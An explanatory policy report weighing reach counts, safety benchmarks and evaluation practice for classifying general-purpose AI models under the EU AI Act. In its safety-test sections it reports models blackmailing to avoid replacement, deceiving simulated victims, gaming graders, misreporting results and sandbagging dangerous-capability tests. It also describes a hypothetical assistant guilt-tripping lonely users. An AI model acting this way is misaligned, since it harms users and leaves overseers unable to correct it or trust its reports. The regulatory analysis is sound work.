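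These experiments measured effects on individuals, and the claim about society depends on those effects adding up. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a social network in which 60% of users let a slightly biased AI alter their messages. In the long run, average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the AI's one-off bias, because users also influenced one another. The shift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority. But this is a simulation, and the result depends on how stubborn its users are. There is good evidence that a biased chatbot can influence its users, but the evidence that one is already changing a whole society is far too weak to justify "almost certainly".

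### Three monthly counts

Direct interaction means giving a model some input and getting a response, for example by typing a question, uploading a document or generating an image. It excludes reading an article that a model wrote, or having a spam filter sort one's email. If indirect exposure counted, nearly every internet user would count as a user of every major model. The drawback of this definition is that it leaves out people like the other 40% in the simulation, whose opinions shifted although they never used the AI.

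Röttger and colleagues want every sufficiently large provider to report three numbers each month for each general-purpose model it offers. They define a "provider" as anyone who makes a model available, including a cloud company that hosts someone else's model.

| Who counts | Where it applies | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users who send more than N requests in a period T | Websites and apps with accounts | One person may use several services |
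| Unique IP addresses that send more than N requests in T | Websites and apps without accounts | One person may use several addresses |
| API users who make more than N requests in T | Programming interfaces (APIs), through which other software uses the model | One account may serve a chatbot with thousands of users |

The study suggests a month for T. N should be above 1, to exclude people who try a model once, but low enough to include casual users. The regulator would add up the numbers for each model, ideally for EU users only. Counting API keys would work badly because one user can create many keys, and keys aren't tied to a particular model. Counting requests would measure total use rather than the number of users.

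Outsiders can see how often people download a model, search for its name or mention it on social media. The researchers reject all such proxies because they can't show how many people in the EU used a model in a given month, or when that number fell below a threshold. Some are also easy to manipulate, and closed models have no download counts. Surveys fail because people may know that they use ChatGPT but seldom know which model answers them, and because a representative survey in every member state each month would be expensive.

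### An invented example

Suppose Company A develops a model and offers it on its own website and through an API. Company B hosts the same model on another website, and a third company uses A's API to run a homework chatbot. Of B's 600,000 users, 150,000 also use A's site, as do 250,000 of the chatbot's 900,000 users. A's 5,000 API accounts include the chatbot's and those of 1,000 people who also have accounts on A's site. There is no other overlap among these groups.

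| Count | Reported | People not already counted above |
|---|---|---|
| A's registered users | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| IP addresses on A's site without an account | 300,000 | 200,000 |
| A's API users | 5,000 | 3,999 |
| B's registered users | 600,000 | 450,000 |
| The chatbot's registered users | 900,000 | 650,000 |
| Total | 3,805,000 | 3,303,999 |

Double counting makes the reported total about 15% too high. According to the study, double counting should have a negligible effect overall, which is plausible for a model with 50 million users and a threshold of 5 million. But if the threshold were 3.5 million, the model with the inflated total would exceed it only because of double counting.

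The total can also be too low. If the chatbot's operator doesn't report, its 650,000 users are counted as a single API account, and the total falls to 2,905,000. Similarly, if only services with at least 5,000 users have to report, 400 apps with 2,000 users each are counted as 400 API users, though up to 800,000 people use them. Someone who sends four requests to each of three services isn't counted at all if N is 5, and an office whose staff share one IP address may be counted as one person.

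It is also hard to decide which versions count as the same model. The study treats a dated version, such as the August 2024 release of GPT-4o, as a separate model, whereas the Commission's guidelines group related versions together. If each version counted separately, a company could stay below a threshold by spreading its users over several versions. Grouping them would prevent this, so the regulator should add up the users of related versions before comparing the total with a threshold.

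### The 10,000 businesses and the missing thresholds

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act presumes a high market impact once a model "has been made available to" at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union, but sets no threshold for end-users. The presumption covers only this criterion, so a model that meets it isn't automatically classified as having systemic risk.

The study's three counts don't fit the annex very well. They don't distinguish businesses from private users, so providers would have to report business users separately before anyone could apply the presumption. They also include only users who make more than N requests, while the annex seems to include businesses that have access to a model but never use it. For an open model that companies download and run themselves, there may be no register of users.

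Röttger and colleagues leave two thresholds open. They expect the threshold for which providers must report to be in the thousands of users, which would include hundreds of providers, and suggest adjusting it to cover perhaps 90% of users or the 100 largest providers. The threshold at which a model's reach becomes relevant to systemic risk would probably be in the millions of users. Setting either threshold sensibly requires data on how users are spread across models, so they propose that reporting begin several months before the thresholds take effect. They do not address whether the Act allows the regulator to require these reports. That could be a serious gap, because the homework chatbot's operator isn't legally the model's provider.

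### Whether reach is enough

Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a popular model well behind the frontier could therefore object that having many users makes a dangerous capability more harmful but can't create systemic risk without such a capability.

The EU AI Act's recitals tend to support the opposite reading. Recital 111, which accepts reach as an alternative, adds that thresholds could take account of "the number of users" a model may affect. Recital 110 says that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach, although that also fits the provider's reading. In its FAQ, the European Commission takes the view that some models below the state of the art may pose systemic risks through reach.

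Recitals and official answers can't override an article. The Commission's best argument comes from the binding text of Annex XIII, which covers models with "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The words "or an impact" would add little if the capabilities were always necessary. The provider could reply that an annex can't widen the definition of systemic risk. A court could accept either argument, so the Commission would be safer using reach to support designating a model that is already close to the frontier.

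Even if a court upheld a designation based on reach, the resulting duties would only partly address the problem. The JRC study examined the third draft of the Code of Practice, which singled out four risks from frontier capabilities and listed discrimination and harm to democratic processes only as further risks to consider. Providers could test for political bias as part of their general risk assessment, but protecting a model's parameters from theft would not reduce it. The researchers also warn that a reach criterion could burden more companies, strain the regulator's resources and draw it into political disputes over what counts as bias.

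### What the Commission has done

As of early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have designated any model under the AI Act because of its reach, and Verdict's report on the start of enforcement in August mentions none. The Commission did designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, but under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online services, according to its announcement *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. That designation is based on user numbers, with a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 31 March, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*.

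OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' wellbeing, undergo a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. These duties address the risks of wide use more directly than the AI Act's do. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* predicts that companies subject to both laws will need to work out where the duties overlap or conflict.

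The designation shows that a large company can count its EU users, but the 159.1 million figure covers users of a service and doesn't show which models they used. The Digital Services Act also applies its threshold of 45 million users to each service separately. If a thousand apps with 50,000 users each ran on the same open model, that model could reach up to 50 million people while every app stayed far below the threshold.

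## Safety tests and a combined rule for classification

User counts and exam scores don't measure how a model behaves. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, the last of the six JRC studies, Vanschoren (2025) argues that a highly capable model isn't necessarily dangerous, and that a model that lags behind on general benchmarks may still help someone carry out a cyberattack. Vanschoren therefore wants classification to take account of safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful answers and behaviour.

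The study says these tests measure propensities, but its examples mix propensities with capabilities. Deceiving users is a harmful propensity. Helping with a nuclear attack, which Vanschoren also counts as a propensity, takes specialist knowledge, so it is mostly a capability, though a narrow one that a general exam can miss. Evidence of a narrow capability is much easier to use under the AI Act than evidence of a propensity, because Annex XIII lists capability evaluations among the criteria for designating a model but doesn't mention propensities, and because the Commission generally disregards safeguards when it classifies a model.

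Propensities have a larger role in the Code of Practice. The final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lists 14 capabilities and ten propensities as possible sources of systemic risk. The propensities include discriminatory bias, lawlessness and "colluding" with other AI systems. But providers that sign the Code must divide each major risk into levels defined by a model's capabilities, while including propensities in those definitions is optional.

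### Four kinds of test

The Code names several methods of evaluation and doesn't rank them. Four of them matter most here:

| Method | What evaluators do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Put the same questions to every model and score the answers | How models compare with each other or with specialists | Whether anyone could use the answers to cause harm |
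| Agent task | Give the model tools and a goal in a closed computer environment | Whether it can complete a long series of steps by itself | Whether it would succeed against real defences |
| Red-teaming | Have experts search freely for ways to make the model misbehave | Failures that nobody thought to write a question about | How common those failures are |
| Human uplift study | Compare people who have the model with people who don't | Whether the model adds anything to what people can already do | Effects too small or rare to appear among a few dozen participants |

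Question sets cost little to run and are easy to repeat. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers in 12 categories, and it keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. According to Vanschoren, who thanks a member of MLCommons for discussions, many models fail on more than 10% of the test. Such results help compare safeguards, but a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, and an unacceptable answer may contain nothing that would work.

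An uplift study comes closest to what a regulator wants to know, because it compares the model with the internet and textbooks that people already have. But it is slow and expensive, and small studies are hard to interpret. If three out of ten people complete a task without the model and six out of ten with it, the success rate has doubled, but a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time even if the model made no difference. A study of this size can also miss a real danger, so a finding of "no significant uplift" is only mildly reassuring.

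Red-teaming can prove that a failure is possible by producing it once, but a week without success may only mean that the testers weren't skilled enough. Vanschoren still considers red-teaming indispensable, because fixed tests can't cover everything a capable model might do.

### The four risks

The Code requires every signatory to analyse four risks, whatever other risks it identifies. Vanschoren worked from the third draft, but the final version has the same four.

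Cyber offence means enabling large, sophisticated cyberattacks, such as those on power or water systems. A model could do this by finding flaws in software, writing code to exploit them, or attacking many targets at once. Vanschoren regards testing for cyber offence as quite mature. CyberSecEval, a set of tests from Meta, covers offensive skills, targeted phishing emails, autonomous attacks, and how easily an outsider can hijack the model with hidden instructions. It draws on standard industry catalogues of software weaknesses and attack techniques. A computer can check whether an attack worked, which has probably helped testing mature because evaluators seldom have to argue about the score.

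CyberGym, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, released in June 2025, is a good example of an agent task. The agent receives a program's code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The test covers 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on about 12%, and newer models have since scored much higher. The task is realistic in that the flaws are real, but the agent is told that a flaw exists, and nobody is defending the system.

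Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks involve a model making such weapons much easier to obtain or use, or making an attack much worse. Evaluators can't let anyone try to obtain or use these weapons, so each test is a proxy for part of that process. Question sets measure specialist knowledge, and uplift studies compare how well people plan with and without a model. Some evaluators also test models with their safeguards removed. Vanschoren describes this work as under way but doesn't assess how mature it is.

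In April 2025, SecureBio and its partners published a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities correctly, and OpenAI's o3 answered about 44% correctly. This is strong evidence that o3 had expert knowledge, but it doesn't establish that a beginner could use that knowledge.

Anthropic came closer to testing that in a trial of Claude Opus 4, which it reported in May. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only the internet, and another also had a version of the model without safeguards. The second group's plans scored about 2.5 times as high. The trial did not test whether participants could carry out their plans, and the groups were small. Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed stronger protections, so it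 introduced them as a precaution.

Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, especially through long conversations in which people don't notice the influence. Vanschoren considers tests for it to be at an early stage. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money. OpenDeception (2025) puts models in 50 scenarios, such as telephone fraud, product promotion and emotional deception, with a second AI playing the victim. It examines the model's reasoning for an intention to deceive, then checks whether the simulated victim was deceived. Across 11 models, it found an intention to deceive in more than 80% of cases and success in more than half.

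Using an AI as the victim makes the test cheaper and spares real people, but the AI may be more or less gullible than a person. The large persuasion experiments with British adults are better evidence of influence on people, although the models in them were told to persuade. Vanschoren's list of manipulation tests also includes TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but a model could do very well on it and still be very good at manipulating people.

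Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Vanschoren calls this area immature too, and his main example is METR's time horizon. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for them. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. In METR's 2025 results, time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a horizon of one hour would grow to eight hours in 21 months.

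The time horizon measures a capability that a model would need to escape control, not whether the model would try. In June 2025, Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers for that kind of propensity. Each model managed email for an invented company, learned that it was about to be replaced, and found compromising information about the manager responsible. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the percentage doesn't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use. The test does show that models will sometimes do such things without being asked.

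The tests for cyber offence are therefore a much better basis for a rule than those for manipulation or loss of control, where propensities matter most. Vanschoren also cites a survey of 144 sets of safety tests and warns that many cover only narrow topics and many contain questions written by language models, which can be unreliable.

### Two tiers

Running all these tests on every general-purpose model would cost too much, so Vanschoren proposes two tiers:

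1. Every general-purpose model takes a set of cheap capability benchmarks, plus quick tests for manipulation and loss of control, for example in simulated chats. A model below the capability threshold that raises no warning signs is normally exempt from further testing.
2. Models above the threshold take thorough tests for particular risks, such as CBRN or cyber offence. So do models intended for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure, however weak they are.

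An expert group would set the capability threshold and decide what counts as a warning sign. Vanschoren suggests updating the tests every six months, and sharing the testing infrastructure so that small developers can afford to use it.

The savings could be large. Suppose there are 200 models, and the first tier costs €1,000 per model and the second €200,000 per model. If 20 models reach the second tier, the total is €4.2 million, compared with €40 million for testing all 200 fully.

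But the first tier omits risks that Vanschoren's argument needs it to cover. Its warning signs include manipulation and loss of control, but not CBRN or cyber offence. A model with mediocre general scores and unusual skill in microbiology would raise no warning sign and would not be tested beyond the first tier, unless its provider intended it for a sensitive use. Safety tests are supposed to catch this sort of model, which a capability index misses. Adding a short set of biology questions and a few hacking exercises to the first tier would fix this with little effort, because usable tests exist in these areas.

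The scheme also uses the least mature tests to screen every model. A weak model that raises a warning sign loses its exemption, but the description of the second tier doesn't mention such models, so it is not entirely clear what happens to them. Presumably they undergo the second-tier tests for the risk in question.

### Two triggers

Vanschoren calls the resulting rule a dual trigger, meaning that classification would depend on both capability benchmarks and safety benchmarks. The study doesn't specify whether one of them is enough. Its recommendation refers to "a combination" of high-impact capabilities and harmful propensities, which suggests that a model needs both. Elsewhere it presents safety tests as a way to find dangerous models "regardless of their general intelligence", which makes sense only if a bad safety result can be enough. The two readings give different outcomes for half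 the possible cases:

| Capability | Safety tests | Either trigger is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Bad | Classified | Classified |
| High | Good | Classified | Not classified |
| Low | Bad | Classified | Not classified |
| Low | Good | Not classified | Not classified |

Only the "either" reading is compatible with the Act. Article 51 (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu) puts a model in the class if it meets "any of the following conditions", and high-impact capabilities are one of them. A provider therefore couldn't use good safety results to get a frontier model out of the class. The Commission could use a bad safety result only when deciding whether to designate a weaker model under Annex XIII.

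That decision would face the same legal objection as one that relied on reach, because the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code also treats a link to high-impact capabilities as an essential characteristic of systemic risk. The Commission would have a stronger legal case if the test had shown that the model matched the most advanced models in a narrow capability.

If either trigger is enough to classify a model, false alarms also add up. Suppose each of the four risks has one test, and each test wrongly flags 5% of harmless models. If the errors are independent, about 19% of harmless models will fail at least one test. A sensible rule would require a second, more thorough test before a flag had any legal effect, and Vanschoren's second tier could provide this test.

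### Objections and replies

Critics can object that existing benchmarks barely test for these risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or carry out AI research on its own.

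The result is less damaging than it sounds, because none of the six benchmarks is a dedicated test of cyber offence, CBRN risks or loss of control. About 59% of the questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge in subjects such as law and history, and another 30% from BBQ, a test of social bias. Prandi and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks are insufficient on their own, and Vanschoren would agree. Their figures are a good argument against accepting a provider's usual benchmark scores as evidence of safety. They don't show that better tests are impossible, though those for manipulation and loss of control are still at an early stage.

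A more technical objection is that some safety tests actually measure general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models, using a method similar to that of the JRC's capability index. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and 0% that they were unrelated.

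| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Social bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

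For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA are therefore capability tests for practical purposes. Using them as a safety trigger would be counterproductive, because higher scores count as safer on all these tests. The most capable models would look the safest and would be the least likely to set off the trigger.

Propensity tests can also correlate strongly with capability, although Ren and colleagues tentatively distinguish between knowing what is right and tending to do it. On the sycophancy test, more capable models behaved worse. The correlation was −66.8%, about as strong as that between two ordinary capability benchmarks but in the opposite direction, so a sycophancy trigger would mostly flag models that a capability trigger had already flagged. The tests that would add most to a dual trigger are those whose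 correlation with capability is near zero, and intuition is a poor guide to which ones those are. Ren and colleagues want the designers of every new safety test to report its correlation with capability, and the AI Office could easily require this. The figures are for models from 2024 or earlier, so they would need to be recalculated.

The hardest objection to answer seems to be that a provider can change a model's behaviour after classification. The Code even lists fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests as an example of a suitable safeguard. Suppose the Commission designates a model because it manipulates users in simulated chats. The provider retrains it, the model passes the test, and after six months the provider asks for a reassessment. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end, including the duty to keep checking for manipulation, even though the next update could bring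 it back.

Supporters could fairly say that the law is working as intended if the model has stopped manipulating people permanently, and outside the test as well. Neither is certain, and a little fine-tuning can undo safety training. Evaluators could reduce the problem by testing the version with the fewest safeguards, which the Code already requires providers to make available to outside evaluators in many cases. But that mostly measures what the model can do, so it turns a propensity test back into a capability test.

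Safety tests therefore seem more useful for deciding what a provider must fix than which models to classify as posing systemic risk. Tests for narrow dangerous capabilities are the exception, because retraining a model to refuse doesn't remove the capability, and a strong result fits the legal definition.

### One model under every rule

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, shows how widely the measures can diverge. The second model in the table is hypothetical. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens using about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It is the default assistant on a popular brand of phone, with 30 million monthly users in the EU and 12,000 business users. It scores 45% on MMLU-Pro, 30% on GPQA-diamond, 35% on MATH level 5 and 70% on HumanEval. In simulated chats, it often uses guilt to stop lonely users from ending the conversation.

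| Measure | Llama 3.1 405B | Invented phone assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's rule of thumb for general-purpose models (10^23 FLOP) | General-purpose | General-purpose |
| Average ability, cut-off 3.5 | 3.73: general-purpose | 2.7: not general-purpose |
| Average ability, cut-off 4.0 | Not general-purpose | Not general-purpose |
| The Act's compute threshold (10^25 FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25: presumed to have high-impact capabilities | No presumption |
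| Proposed compute threshold (10^26 FLOP) | No presumption | No presumption |
| Three-step screen | Misses the GPQA mark (35.9% against 40%) | Out at the first step |
| Capability index, GPT-4o as reference (0.99) | 0.52: below the line | −0.91: below the line |
| Reach, with a threshold in the millions | No reliable count | Relevant to systemic risk |
| Safety tests | No significant uplift in Meta's own studies | Warning sign for manipulation |

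Of the measures applied to Llama, compute and capability differ most. The compute estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* will never fall, because it measures training that Meta did in 2024. A fixed compute threshold therefore classifies Llama as a leading model permanently, while under the capability index it can drop out of that class as other models overtake it.

The screen and the index give the same result, but the screen's result is less convincing. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, Llama missed the GPQA mark by 4.1 percentage points, little more than the standard error on that test, and narrowly passed on MATH level 5. If the screen removed only models that missed both marks, Llama would continue to the index and fail there.

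The ability scores are used first, to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all. Llama qualifies with a cut-off of 3.5 but not with 4.0, the cut-off Burden and colleagues favour in their Joint Research Centre study. At 4.0, neither Llama nor GPT-4o would be subject to the Act's duties for general-purpose models, even though Llama used 380 times the compute in the Commission's rule of thumb. The index, the reach criterion and the safety tests would also be irrelevant to both models, because only general-purpose models can pose systemic risk under the Act.

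Reach is hard to apply to Llama because companies can download the model and run it themselves. The methods for comparing an original model with an altered version don't apply, because Llama is the original. A company that modified it would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for the result to count as a new model under the one-third rule. That is more than the Act's threshold for the total training compute of a systemic-risk model.

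Meta ran human uplift studies before releasing Llama in 2024. In one, 62 company volunteers tried hacking exercises, first with only the internet and then with the model as well. Neither novices nor experts did significantly better with the model. In another, the model gave people no significant help in planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. These results suggest that Llama wouldn't have met a safety trigger at the time. But Meta was testing its own product, and people have since learned to get more out of such models.

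Under current law, the compute presumption puts Llama in the systemic-risk class unless Meta successfully contests the classification. Meta would need evidence like the scores in the table, and the index result in particular would give it a good case. Meta also has until August 2027, the deadline for older models, to comply.

The phone assistant, by contrast, falls far below the threshold on every compute and capability measure, yet it is probably doing more harm to ordinary people than Llama is. Röttger and colleagues would count its reach as a relevant factor, and under Vanschoren's scheme it would lose its exemption from further tests because of the warning sign. With 12,000 business users, it also meets the presumption of high market impact in Annex XIII. It could be classified as a systemic risk if either trigger were enough, but not if both were required.

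The Commission could try to designate the model as posing systemic risk, but the provider would reply that making people feel guilty takes no high-impact capability. That objection would be reasonable, since even a model small enough to run on a laptop can shift people's opinions. Most of the duties that follow from designation would also fail to address the problem. Article 5 of the Act, which bans AI systems that cause significant harm through manipulative or deceptive techniques, fits this case better. It applies regardless of the model's size, and the results of the simulated chats could help a regulator decide whether to investigate.

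## Test conditions that change a model's score

In the JRC's trial of the capability index, DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro. The proposed screen stops testing models that score below 65%, so it would have excluded one of the strongest models of early 2025 at the first step. R1 reasons at length before it answers, and according to Hobbhahn and colleagues, it repeatedly ran out of tokens before submitting an answer. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1's base model but reasons much less, scored 76.3% in the same trial.

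R1's other scores also suggested that something had gone wrong. It got 7.1% on GPQA-diamond, where guessing would give about 25%, and a model seldom does that much worse than chance unless it leaves questions unanswered. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, may have had a similar problem. It got 80.5% on HumanEval but 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. The researchers flagged only R1 and warned that they might have missed other cases.

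If R1 was right on 80% of the questions it finished, a score of 49.9% would mean that it finished about 62% of all the questions. Ignoring the unfinished questions would raise R1's score above the mark but overstate its ability, because hard questions are probably the ones that reach the limit. It would be better to raise the limit, run the test again and report the share of unfinished answers next to the score.

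### Prompts, token limits and tools

R1 failed because of its elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings an evaluator uses to bring out what a model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to set these in advance. On the four question-and-answer benchmarks, the model would get no worked examples, reason step by step and run at a temperature of 1 (temperature controls how much its answers vary). They think this is detailed enough to make deliberately poor elicitation unlikely on such tests, but their list doesn't include a token limit, the setting that caused R1's failure.

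A fixed prompt can also suit one model better than another. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell a test from real use, and compared a standard set of five questions with sets chosen for each model. The standard set, which earlier researchers had picked for GPT-4.1, understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect result gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did better with their own sets, while GPT-5.4 did about equally well with either. Some prompts that worked very well on one model gave near-chance results on another.

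Using the same prompt for every model is therefore consistent but not entirely fair. Li and colleagues chose each model's questions using a fifth of the material and checked the choice on the rest. An official test could do something similar, with the same budget for every model, and fix the prompt before the scored run. That would cost more and give providers more to dispute, but it would have given the evaluators a chance to notice R1's problem in time.

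Tools affect a model's score most when it works as an agent. Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it run commands, edit files and keep track of its work. Weak scaffolding can make a model that programs well score badly. Hobbhahn and colleagues would require at least a command line, a Python tool and a tool for making precise edits to code. They note that the basic agent in Inspect, the open-source testing framework they recommend, lacks good editing tools.

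The study doesn't require the best possible scaffolding, because classifying models requires only the differences between them. That argument works if a modest set-up lowers every model's score equally, which the study doesn't test. A developer may have trained its model with particular tools, and that model's score could fall more than its rivals' scores when it has to use different ones.

Spending more on computation can also raise a model's score. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 studies by JRC researchers, cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. A provider could advertise the result of an expensive run and send the AI Office the result of a cheap one without falsifying either, so the AI Office should ask for both results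 and the settings used for each.

### Leaked questions and faulty scoring

The best-known error that raises scores is contamination, in which test questions end up in a model's training data. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor gave GPT-4 programming problems from the competition website Codeforces. It regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published later, which suggests that it had memorised the earlier answers. In October 2024, other researchers found that developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only nine of 30 models. Both results appear in the review by Eriksson and colleagues. They are old for this field, but public questions can still leak in the same way.

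Contamination can cause a mediocre model to be classified as advanced, which burdens its provider with duties it shouldn't have. If the reference model is contaminated, the cut-off rises, and clean models that are just as capable fall below it. Testing every model, including the reference model, on the same secret questions would address both problems.

An agent can also get a high score without doing the task, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The testing company Gray Swan measured how often this happened in 25 scenarios, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates may not be the same on other tests, but such large differences could easily change a ranking.

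Evaluators therefore have to read carefully what the agent did, as well as check its score. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative write-up of a couple of days' work, describes an automatic grader that marked some of Claude Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. The marks first looked like mistakes by the grader, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

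### One try or several

A model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next, so its score can vary between runs. The amount of variation can differ even between models with the same average score. For example, a model that always gets the same 99 of GPQA-diamond's 198 questions right scores 50% every time. A model with an even chance on each question also averages 50%, but its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 3.6 percentage points. Averaging three runs, as Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend for this test, reduces that to about 2.1 points. They recommend only one run for MMLU-Pro, which is easier to justify because that test has far more questions.

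Many benchmark designers don't check how much a model's score varies between runs. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks. No more than ten of the benchmarks reported repeated runs or statistical significance, and only four came with scripts for reproducing the results.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) studied both repeated tries and changes of wording. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in families of four close variants, and tested 18 models on them. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

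On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right, and they got at least one right answer in every family. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Small error rates compound over repeated tries. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time.

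These questions exaggerate how unreliable models are on easy tasks in general. Each family was developed from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam leaves out the easy questions that all five reliably answered. Two of the models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which could make comparisons between developers slightly unfair. About 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where more reasoning time helped much less than it did on text. The four benchmarks in the JRC trial are text-only and would miss most of these failures.

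Whether a regulator should count occasional or consistent success depends on the legal question. For high-impact capabilities, which concern what a model is able to do, the best of several tries is often the relevant measure, because a criminal who needs one working exploit can run the model 50 times and keep the best result. Consistency matters more for the definition of a general-purpose model, which requires the model to perform tasks "competently". A tool that fails one time in seven on something simple is hard to call competent. The JRC proposals mostly use average success, which falls between counting the best try and requiring consistent success.

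### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

Careful testing doesn't help if the questions are poor. The critics that Eriksson and colleagues review object most strongly to benchmarks that claim to measure general ability, because the designers often haven't defined what these benchmarks measure. A legal exam, for instance, tests recall and multiple-choice technique, which take up little of a lawyer's time. One model seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains.

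The review also finds that benchmarks concentrate on text and, in safety testing, on English. They usually give a model a single score that doesn't show how or when the model fails. Companies use high scores in their marketing, which gives them little reason to look for weaknesses in the tests. A benchmark can also become standard because it came out alongside a popular model, which undermines the JRC proposal's use of citation counts to choose benchmarks.

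Hobbhahn and colleagues cite the review and want benchmarks selected carefully, but they have a reasonable answer to the broadest criticism, that benchmarks measure only their own quirks. If that were true, benchmarks would rank models in unrelated orders. In practice, the rankings tend to agree, and Hobbhahn and colleagues cite research in which the order of machine-learning methods on one dataset largely held on another. This supports using benchmarks to compare models, but it doesn't establish what the comparison means, because several exam-style tests could agree with one another and all miss the same practical skill.

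The review started from well-cited critical papers, followed their references, and kept work that was mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks. A search like that will find many flaws but can't show how many benchmarks have them. Three of its seven authors later edited the JRC study on the capability index, so the people who oversaw that proposal knew these objections well.

### When a low score is worth money

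Developers normally want a high score, but a provider that hopes to avoid the extra duties may prefer a low one, especially if its model is near the cut-off. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging. A provider can sandbag by training the model to fail or by testing it badly, and a model might also sandbag without being told to.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The provider can sandbag by training the model to fail or by testing it badly, and a model might also sandbag without being told to.

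Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on tests of dangerous capabilities. Both models did so while maintaining their performance on harmless tests. The researchers also trained models to hide particular capabilities or to reach a chosen score. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report accepts that people could instruct a current model to underperform on dangerous-capability tests, or that the model could choose to, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring.

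Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to deter providers, since customers see a low score as a sign of a poor model. This is plausible for well-known tests of mathematics or programming. It is much less so for a test of knowledge about pathogens, where few customers care about the result and a low score may even look reassuring. The study's other remedies would each catch something different:

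| Remedy | What it could catch or prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | A provider that chooses a weak prompt or unsuitable settings | A model trained to do badly under any prompt |
| Hidden test set | A model that does unusually well or badly on the public questions only | Underperformance across a whole subject |
| Ban on training on test questions, backed by statistical checks | Odd patterns of right and wrong answers | Training on other material that has the same effect |
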